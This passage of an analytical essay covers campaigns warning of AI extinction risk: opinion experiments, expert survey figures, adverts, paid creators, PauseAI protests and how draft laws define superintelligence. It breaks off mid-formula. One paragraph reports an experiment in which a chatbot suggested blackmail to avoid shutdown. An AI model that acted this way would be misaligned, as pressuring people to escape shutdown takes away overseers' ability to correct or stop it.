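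A messenger's authority may matter less than campaigners assume. Brodeur, of the University of Ottawa, reports that in an online experiment about AI's energy use, negative messages raised support for regulation, but it hardly mattered whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. The finding may not carry over to superintelligence, which needs more expert interpretation than energy bills do. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) concludes that public belief "rose on cue" after AI company staff issued warnings in September 2026, but the polls from before and after the warnings can't show a rise because they asked different questions. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Just after the warnings, 63% told the pollster Public First that there was at least a moderate risk of it. "Moderate risk" is a lower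 bar than "somewhat likely", and 26 of the 63 points came from people who chose "moderate".

How long these effects last is unknown. Hoes and Gilardi reported no later survey of the same people, and Hou and colleagues measured opinions in a single session. A shift of a quarter of a point could fade within days or grow with repeated exposure to the message, and a campaign needs to know which when deciding how often to repeat an advert.

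### The Harvard study

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied how hearing the case for AI extinction risk at length affects people's views. On 11 March 2026 Soares, MIRI's president, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

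About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed the same optional, anonymous survey before and after. In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that outsiders leave the companies largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%.

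The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because a median reported as the midpoint of a range can move by 20 points when only a few people cross the 60% line. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

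| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The newcomers changed their estimates most, although all the groups had started with similar ones. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that experts become more sceptical. The talk probably told the experts little they had not already considered.

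Other answers moved in the same direction. Average confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement went from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%.

The audience chose to spend a Wednesday evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They were unusually interested in the subject and put the risk at about 50% before the talk began. The 70% figure therefore doesn't represent public opinion, and the study doesn't show how the talk would affect people who would never have come. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left unconvinced, the results for the matched group also overstate the effect.

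Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of the rest of the evening. Random changes of mind are an unlikely explanation, because they would have gone up and down about equally often. But people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and newcomers may feel this most. A better study would randomly assign people to this talk, a talk by a sceptic or an unrelated lecture, and ask them again a month later. Someone else should also run it, because Soares was both the speaker and an author. The study is reasonable evidence that interested newcomers can take an hour of this argument seriously, but it does not show whether describing the risk as extinction persuades people better than another framing.

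### Do experts give extinction a greater than 10% chance?

Extinction campaigns rely heavily on what experts believe, so they need to report experts' estimates accurately. One source for the "more than 10%" figure is a single person, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on aligning AI with human intentions. CBS News reported that on 9 September 2026 he said there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans". SmarterArticles quotes him as calling this his personal view about the next decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered current risks low and that the figure assumed a lack of proper safeguards. Some coverage left out those qualifications.

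The other main source is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, from which Kestin and Soares adapted their question. In the original version, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A campaigner can therefore correctly write that "on average, AI researchers put the risk at 16%", but not that "most AI researchers think there is a greater than 10% chance", since at least half answered 5% or less.

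The question covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs, as well as extinction, so a respondent's figure for extinction alone could be lower. The question set no deadline, while Hubinger spoke of ten years. The survey is three years old, and researchers who have since watched AI prove famous theorems might answer differently. The 2023 extinction statement, which campaigners often cite next to these figures, contains no probability. A person could sign it believing the risk was 1%, because a 1% chance of everyone dying would still deserve priority.

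Campaigners can honestly say that in a 2023 survey, the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. That is less exciting than the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the title with an argument about how AI systems work, and they may be right, but campaigners who repeat it can't present its certainty as the view of the surveyed experts.

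Concrete messages can also be misleading. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that vivid stories make people think an event is more common than it may be, and they recommend such stories for raising the issue's profile "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner can tell a true story about a child's death and still leave parents with a false idea of the danger. Giving the frequency, or admitting that nobody knows it, would fix this but make the story somewhat less moving. A group that fears extinction but talks only about jobs should say what law it ultimately wants, or supporters may later feel used.

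### Are the warnings advertising?

Some critics think extinction talk helps the companies it seems to accuse. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning about AI's extraordinary power can double as a pitch for it. A product that might end the world must be very capable, and investors and business customers pay for capability. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, has called Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) accept in *Expert Comment* that the companies are giving such warnings, but the lesson they draw is that the public, which funds and fuels the technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth. The sales-pitch objection matters to campaigners because ControlAI displays the lab heads' signatures as evidence.

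The usual reply is that a statement can serve someone's interests and still be true. Many people who give the warning also have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI more than two decades before ChatGPT. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives", according to SmarterArticles. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, but he said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one, a statement unlikely to help sell its products. The objection has more force against chief executives, who can warn of disaster while raising money to build the technology they warn about. Even their motives are uncertain. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly agreed, which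 could reflect real fear, a wish to shape the coming rules, or both. In Public First's poll, about half of Americans thought the AI leaders who gave such warnings believed them.

The experiments partly support each side. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made AI seem more powerful, at least as a cause of catastrophe, as the critics would predict. However, Hou and colleagues' Doomsday readers ended up with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety tests, which few companies would want from their marketing. Both teams studied the general public, while the customers in the critics' argument are mainly investors and companies. Testing that argument would require showing them extinction warnings and measuring what they buy.

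## Reaching the public through adverts, online creators and protest

Messages that do well in survey experiments still have to reach the wider public. Campaigners buy adverts, sponsor YouTubers, write books, march, and occasionally go on hunger strike or get themselves arrested. The costs vary widely. The Future of Life Institute budgeted up to $8 million for a single advertising campaign, about 13 times what PauseAI spent on all its work in three years.

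| Channel | How campaigners expect it to work | What they count | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid adverts | Viewers press lawmakers for rules | Money spent, clicks, friendly election results | What would have happened without the adverts |
| Online creators | A trusted presenter introduces the subject | Views | Whether viewers believed it, or already did |
| Books | Readers get the whole argument, and the authors get interviews | Bestseller rank, reviews | Who bought the book, and what they thought afterwards |
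| Lawful protest | Politicians see that voters care | Attendance, local groups, press coverage | How many marchers share the organisers' main aim |
| Civil disobedience | Sacrifice or disruption forces people to pay attention | Arrests, days without food, headlines | Whether attention turns into sympathy |

Views and attendance measure only reach, so a campaign needs a control group to measure persuasion, like the one in Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments. Suppose 60% of a video's viewers say afterwards that AI could escape human control. If 60% of similar people who never watched it say the same, the video probably changed nothing. If only 50% of them do, the video may have raised agreement by ten percentage points. The view count could be the same in either case. Attendance is an even worse guide to persuasion, since nearly everyone who marches agreed with the cause beforehand.

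### Paid adverts

The Future of Life Institute launched "Protect What's Human" on 9 February 2026. Hardin (2026) reports in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* that the institute "could spend up to $8 million", starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The institute also describes the project as opening with a national advertising campaign, which is the same campaign as the one starting in these five states.

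North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online adverts, according to Cardinal & Pine's *NC ad campaign calls for AI regulations to protect what's human* (2026). That is about 11 cents for each of the state's roughly 11 million residents.

The two adverts, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show farmers, carpenters, and parents talking to their children. Combs, in *'Protect what's human': Activists in $8m advertising blitz against AI*, quotes the narrator of one as saying that "our hands built America", while the other is about whether children will still grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. The closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI." The adverts follow the advice to lead with jobs and children, but a viewer could agree with everything in them and still oppose the ban on superintelligence that the institute also wants.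 Its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, told Cardinal & Pine that the public has "to demand change from the government" and that the "bare minimum" was external safety testing before companies deploy AI systems.

Two days after the November midterm elections, Kleinman (2026), the institute's head of US policy, wrote in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that Americans had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He gave no evidence that the adverts contributed. Americans were already becoming less positive about AI, and candidates win or lose for many other reasons.

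A better test would vary at random when and how heavily adverts run. During the 2006 election for governor of Texas, Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw persuaded Rick Perry's campaign to let them do this with its television adverts in different parts of the state, and they polled voters throughout. They reported in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) that the adverts had a strong effect, which had mostly vanished about a week later. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments with 34,000 people and found that the average presidential campaign advert moved opinion of a candidate by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. People have weaker opinions about superintelligence than about presidential candidates, so an advert might move them further, though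 they might forget it just as fast. Nobody can say how well the institute's adverts worked until it runs a comparison of this kind.

In November 2026, MIRI took the opposite approach to content with an advert that puts extinction first. It planned to show the advert in cinemas alongside outdoor advertising in New York. On the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) objected in *rcc's Shortform* that the advert never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone. Most people already agree that extinction would be bad, so a viewer who doesn't see how AI leads to it learns little. Another forum member replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea. Both are guessing about how audiences think, which MIRI could check with a survey.

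Smaller groups often report clicks. AIGSI × AISGF, a pair of small nonprofits, say that their adverts get at least ten times the usual click rate on Reddit, which they put at 0.2–0.6%, and that users of their chatbot moved on average nearly halfway towards "Completely changed my mind". Even at a click rate of 6%, 94% of the people who saw an advert ignored it. The chatbot's users chose to talk to it and then to rate it, so people who gave up in irritation are probably missing from the average.

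Petitions have a similar weakness. The campaign group Ekō wants one million signatures for its *Pro Human Declaration*, which supports broad principles such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". As with polls on such principles, a signature would not show what the signer thinks about superintelligence.

### Online creators

For about a decade, wealthy donors concerned about AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince universities, governments and other elite institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how some of the groups they support have now turned to YouTube and TikTok. ControlAI's figures show the appeal of paying creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration received 1.6 million and an episode of the science show SciShow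 that it sponsored received 1.8 million.

The comparison shows that paying an established creator is a good way to reach people, but it is little evidence of how much the message itself attracted them. SciShow has a large audience that watches whatever it publishes, so many of those people would have watched an episode on another subject. The account also omits what ControlAI paid, so there is no way to calculate the cost per view or tell whether adverts would have been cheaper.

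View counts also depend heavily on how a video is presented. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid shutdown. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video got 10 million views. The new title presumably did not make the video's argument any more persuasive. But creators can reach people the campaigns would otherwise miss. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and makes TikTok videos about AI and work, told the newspaper that about 70% of her audience are women and that many of them might never hear from the Bay Area's AI safety community.

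Paying creators also raises questions about their honesty. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley for about a dozen creators, requires that 60% of what they publish during the programme deal with AI's effects on society. It doesn't formally require them to reach a particular conclusion. A fellow could comply by making videos about automation at work, or even videos mocking predictions of doom, although someone hoping for a second grant might hesitate to mock them.

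YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, so viewers of a sponsored episode can take the payment into account. Grants and fellowships are harder to spot because they support a person over time. A creator might accept money in March and post an apparently independent video about superintelligence in October. A funder could publish the name of everyone it supports, how much they receive and any conditions, and ask creators to mention the grant whenever they cover the subject.

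The case of Hank Green, SciShow's co-founder, should reassure anyone worried that sponsorship compromises creators' independence. He did the paid post for ControlAI, but he also did unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then told reporters that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His candour is less encouraging for ControlAI, which paid him to deliver a warning he did not find convincing.

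### A book as a campaign

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. A book can include the steps of an argument that a 60-second advert must leave out, and its launch gives authors a reason to appear on podcasts and in newspapers. MIRI treated the book as a campaign from the start and asked supporters to pre-order copies, because early orders count towards first-week sales, which can put a book on the bestseller lists if they are high enough.

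The book reached the New York Times bestseller list. The newspaper ranks titles by weekly sales but does not publish the number of copies sold, so the ranking does not show how many people bought the book or read it. MIRI had also urged its followers to buy early, so the ranking partly reflects how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed with it.

Reviewers were divided. The Guardian's reviewer took the argument seriously. New Scientist ran a review under a headline saying that AI wasn't going to kill us all, and Stephen Marche, in The New York Times, found the authors exasperating. Even a hostile review makes readers aware of the argument, which may help a campaign that complains few people have heard it. The best evidence on persuasion comes from Soares's talk at Harvard about the book, where interested newcomers raised their estimates of the risk. Readers who spend several hours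 with the book might change their minds more than that audience did, but nobody seems to have surveyed them before and after reading it.

### PauseAI and the missing constituency

PauseAI's leaders think that good arguments alone will not get politicians to act. They describe a briefing in which a member of the European Parliament believes what an expert tells her about AI but does nothing, because acting would use up political capital and no voter has ever written to her about it. They encountered a milder version of this in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with them at their Brussels conference but asked for more public support. When an Australian volunteer first met with a politician's office, a staff member told him that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

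On this theory, the movement's job is to turn private worry into a group of voters that politicians can see and count. Its organisers borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress the powerful by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A clumsy letter is useful if it is one of hundreds, because it shows that the writer cares enough to spend an evening on it and may remember the issue at the next election. PauseAI leaves most of the drafting of laws to other groups. It wants an organised public ready when a frightening event makes politicians willing to act, since there would be no time to build one then.

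Local groups do much of this work. In Germany, a volunteer works full time on local groups. The volunteer travels to a new city, helps somebody there run a first event, and then adds the group to a monthly call so that it can survive if its leader moves away. Members hand out leaflets, give talks and write to their representatives. National groups run their own affairs under a common charter, and the global organisation can withdraw their right to use the name.

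PauseAI has done all this on about $600,000 since 2023, which its leaders cite as proof of efficiency. The small budget is also a sign of fragility, since in June 2026 they warned that their money would run out in October. A donation then extended their funding by about two months.

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. By early 2025 its largest in Britain had drawn fewer than 50, and in February 2026 about 300 marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in London. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction': AI Protesters Take Scientists' Warning to Downing Street* (2026) reports that protesters gathered outside Downing Street in September. On 21 November a larger PauseAI march went from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports hundreds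 of people at the march, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports about a thousand.

The disagreement over November's attendance matters because PauseAI UK says its protests double in size roughly every seven months. If 1,000 people came in November, attendance had doubled about every five months since February. If 500 came, it had doubled in about a year. Few movements could sustain either rate. The organisers imagine a march of a million people, which would take ten doublings from 1,000, or almost six years at seven months each. They expect to reach it sooner, but their scenario relies on an AI disaster that suddenly draws large crowds.

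Attendance figures also don't record why people marched. PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and each brought about half the marchers. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion brought out hundreds more in London on 5 December. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage as reasons to come, and calls for democratic oversight. Many of these marchers have never asked for a halt to superintelligence, so including them all would overstate the number of people demanding one.

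The same mixture exists inside PauseAI. A founding director of its Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. This is one organiser's guess about one country, but it goes against his own side's interest. He says the branch steers conversations back to extinction. In London, by contrast, someone who joined the February march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned it. PauseAI's leaders later wrote that people worried about present harms had "converged on the pause ask" at a citizens' assembly after the march. The marcher remembered tables of about eight people listing their concerns, and did not think anybody had changed their mind.

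Critics within the AI safety community fear that someone else will take over a crowd like this. A skilled politician could lead people who dislike AI in general towards a law against data centres, or towards rules that protect the largest companies from competition. PauseAI's answer is its charter and its single demand, which is at least hard to misread because it is also the group's name. Critics also doubt that politicians always need public demand before they act. In June 2026, as Lawfare has described, the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks, though no mass movement had demanded it. PauseAI's leaders concede that governments can act alone, but reply that another president can undo such a sudden decision. This seems right for a treaty that would have to last through many elections, but less convincing for a temporary emergency measure.

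### Hunger strikes and blockades

Some activists think lawful marches are too easy to ignore. In early September 2025, Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and The Verge reported that he was still there on the seventeenth day. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began another outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if the other leading companies did the same. He ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons.

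A few months later, Hassabis said he would support a slowdown if others joined. The strike may not have been the reason, since journalists had been asking him about a slowdown too and he had already signed the extinction statement in 2023. The demand was also easy to meet, because it committed DeepMind to nothing unless all its rivals slowed down too.

Stop AI's blockades are meant to bring its case to court as well as to attract media coverage. San Francisco police arrested three of its members outside OpenAI in February 2025, and the group hoped to use the resulting trial to present the danger of extinction to a jury. In November 2025 an investigator for the public defender walked on stage during a talk by Altman to serve him with a subpoena, which attracted worldwide coverage. Later that month, the press also covered OpenAI's lockdown of its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat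 from a person formerly associated with Stop AI.

### Do disruptive protesters help or hurt moderate groups?

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's extreme wing on its moderate wing the radical flank effect. It can be positive if militants make moderates look reasonable, or negative if the public blames the whole movement for what the militants do. Herbert Haines found in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984) that donations to moderate American civil rights groups grew as other activists became more militant in the 1960s. But much else changed in those years, so his data cannot establish whether militancy caused the increase.

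Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested the effect directly in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change, participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. Only the description of the second group varied. When that group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

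Militant protest usually reduces support for the groups that carry it out. In six experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found that people consistently gave less support to movements that blocked roads or vandalised property than to those that protested more gently. Militant protest could still raise support for moderate groups, because people can turn against a group that blocks roads and warm to one that writes letters.

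Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same British adults before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, they reported that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.9%. The whole country heard about the protest, so the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison.

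Violent protest may have a different effect. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets, to estimate the effect of the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968. It concluded that the protests moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, who were promising law and order. The range is wide and the evidence is about voters' reactions to unrest in 1968, but it suggests that attention doesn't always help a cause.

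These results carry over to AI only in part, because the contrast effect requires people to tell the two groups apart. Most Britons had heard of Friends of the Earth long before Just Stop Oil existed, but few people know PauseAI, and "Stop AI" sounds like another name for it. Opponents also have reason to encourage the confusion. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that after the firebomb attack on Altman's home in April 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and other industry figures blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". That label covers both researchers and marchers. For this reason, as well as the moral one, PauseAI's policy of publicly disowning anyone who advocates violence is sensible.

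Friends of the Earth could also offer the public a milder programme than Just Stop Oil's, whereas ControlAI and Stop AI both want a ban. A blockade might therefore make ControlAI's staff seem more reasonable without making a ban seem more moderate. The groups most likely to gain would be those asking only for audits and safety tests. The experiments measured support for organisations, so they don't show whether any increase would extend to support for a law.

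## How a law can define AI that is too powerful

Campaigners who win public support for a ban still have to define what it bans. "Superintelligence" is clear enough for a petition, but a criminal law needs a more precise definition. The UK bill provides for sentences of up to life imprisonment and the US bill for up to 20 years, and courts in both countries expect criminal laws to make clear in advance what is illegal. American judges strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for ordinary people to tell what they forbid. In Britain, Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires offences to be clear enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, which acts would be criminal.

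It is unusually hard for a law to give AI developers fair warning because they don't know exactly what a model can do until they have trained and tested it. If the law depends on the test results, a company could spend months on a model in good faith and discover that it has committed a crime only after the dangerous system exists.

For other products, legislators have often solved this problem by choosing something they can count. The 1994 US ban on assault weapons covered any new magazine that held more than ten rounds, or that someone could readily convert to hold more. A manufacturer could check a design against this limit before making any magazines. But a countable feature is only a proxy for the danger and may not match it. Researchers at the Institute for Law & AI call this mismatch "governance misspecification", and they discuss "frontier AI" and compute thresholds as examples of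 proxy terms. A poor definition can miss systems that legislators meant to stop, catch systems that nobody meant to ban, or both.

### What a system could do to the state

The UK bill defines superintelligence by its possible effects. Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, applies the term to any AI system that "can cause serious damage" to national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The version Sobel introduced may differ from this draft in places.

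This definition does not mention intelligence, which fits ControlAI's emphasis on power. The group took a similar approach when it worked with Sobel on a "kill switch" amendment to another bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". A system would have to be able to do all three, so the amendment's definition is probably narrower than clause 3's.

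In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, the lawyer Katalina Hernandez objects to proposals that ban whatever could lead to human extinction. She argues that such a rule "cannot trigger until after the damage is done", when nobody would be left to enforce it. She wants the law to make developers liable for reaching a risky intermediate state, whatever they intended, as product safety and export control laws already do. Her model is nuclear treaties, which banned concrete precursors.

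The word "can" in clause 3 answers part of this objection. Prosecutors would only have to show that an AI system could overthrow the government, not wait until it did. However, nobody can safely test whether a system could neutralise the British army, so the case would rest on simulations and expert opinion. A developer planning a training run would have even less evidence. Clause 3 therefore works better as a statement of what Parliament would be trying to prevent than as a limit for engineers to apply. ControlAI seems to have recognised this, because the next three clauses list precursors, much as Hernandez recommends.

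Clause 3 would not cover a system that could bring down another country's government but not Britain's. It could also cover software that the British army develops for its own use, because the prohibition applies to the Crown and an AI system that could defeat a modern army might well be able to defeat the British one. "Circumvent" makes the test easier to meet than the rest of the clause suggests, since ordinary criminals often circumvent the police. The draft also leaves open whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or just one.

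### Comparison with people

The US bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, defines superintelligence by two alternative tests. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a system qualifies if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first test is closer to what most people mean by "superintelligence". The second resembles clause 3, with humanity in place of the British state.

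The sponsors raised the threshold for coverage before they introduced the bill on 23 September 2026. Sanders and Casar's summary from three weeks earlier, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The change could decide whether a real product is legal. Axios noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. If the model qualifies as AGI, as Brockman suggested, it would probably have met the early definition but not necessarily the later one, because a system can match human performance without exceeding it.

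Evaluators would still have to decide which people to compare a model with. An AI model might know more tax law than a typical adult but less than a good tax lawyer. The Future of Life Institute's definition settles this by referring to outperforming "all humans", but it doesn't settle which tasks to compare. No agreed list of cognitive tasks exists, and the result depends on how evaluators draw one up. For example, if they divided arithmetic into a thousand small tasks, a pocket calculator could outperform all humans at most of the tasks on the list. Two honest evaluators using different lists could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

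The comparison would miss a system that designed viruses better than any biologist but was mediocre at everything else, although the bill's second test might catch it. The comparison would also catch a system that answered questions brilliantly but could not act on its answers. Some campaigners would want to ban that system too, since its owner could connect it to the internet in an afternoon.

### Precursors

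Instead of waiting for superintelligence itself, a law can restrict precursors, meaning abilities, resources or lines of research that could lead to it. ControlAI's draft has three lists. The first covers measurable resources, and the Home Secretary would have to put computing power on it. The second covers four skills that would suggest a system was getting close to superintelligence:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
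- manipulating people into actions that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm
- obtaining enough money or credit to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- designing or procuring dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

A system has one of these skills only if it can use that skill "independently". It still counts as independent if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if people merely carry out its instructions. The manipulation skill excludes persuading people to express opinions or do other things that the right to free expression protects, so a chatbot would not qualify just because it wins political arguments.

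The third list covers research goals and would have to include automated AI research, defined as enabling AI systems to do a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". Examples include choosing hypotheses or designing training methods without a person's approval before each main stage. This could leave a large loophole, because a laboratory might have a manager approve the AI's plans every morning without reading them. The draft rules out that kind of token supervision for the four skills but not for automated research.

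The US bill would prohibit systems that display any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Del Schlangen, writing in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026, reports that the first is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Hacking is another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and a system's ability to modify its own functions.

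Developers can test for many of these abilities, which makes precursors a more practical criterion than whether a system could defeat the police. But the lists also describe ordinary software. A poker program that bluffs can deceive humans, and a spam filter that retrains itself arguably modifies its own functions. Under the UK draft, a hedge fund's trading system might have the money-making skill if it ran without meaningful supervision. The draft reduces this problem by focusing on improvements to a skill rather than the skill itself, but the same training that makes a model better at finding bugs in its owner's code can make it better at breaking into other people's. The drafters anticipated this and would have ministers write rules about abilities that are "liable to produce transferable gains" in the listed skills, which could include general reasoning.

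A list also misses whatever its drafters didn't think of. If an AI system gained power in an unexpected way, its developer might have no listed skill to watch for. The UK draft lets ministers add to the lists with Parliament's approval, but somebody has to notice the danger first.

### Training compute

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, covers AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the bill.

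Developers can estimate the total number of operations before they start training. For a standard language model, the usual rule of thumb is *C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*, where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹² × 1.67 × 10¹³, or about 10²⁶ operations. With 30,000 chips that each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take about 96 days. The developer would know all these figures in advance, and the owner of the data centre would know some of them, so this definition gives clearer warning than any other.

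According to Stan, the Sanders–Casar bill's pause would cover "advanced" systems above a threshold ten times lower, 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above the same threshold carry systemic risk. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, so the pause would apply even to new models trained with only as much computation as that model, which was released in March 2023.

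Counting operations measures how much computation goes into a model, not how dangerous the model is. Researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations. If their methods became twice as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ after about 3.3 years, and a law that kept the old threshold would no longer cover it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require the energy secretary to propose ways of keeping the rules relevant as "algorithmic efficiency" improves. A developer can also stay below the threshold by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by giving a finished model more time to work on each problem.

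The line could also catch an enormous model that only forecasts the weather. That would matter less under S. 2938 than under a ban, because the bill requires developers to submit their systems to government testing before deploying them. An unnecessary test wastes some time and money, while an unnecessary ban could deprive the public of a useful product. A rough number is therefore more acceptable in a law that requires testing than in one that sends people to prison.

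### Measured performance

A law could also define AI as too powerful once it reaches a set score on a capability test. The closest American bill so far, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would monitor AI systems but not ban them. According to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the act would track how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own. This is the ability that most worries people who fear recursive self-improvement.

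On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Companies would set these limits by agreement, but legislators could write the same kind of limit into a law. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure for setting the limits.

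Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, gives a probability to every word that might come next. The tester looks up the probability it gave to the word that actually came. If that was always one in four, the perplexity is 4, because the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. For a passage of *n* words, the formula is

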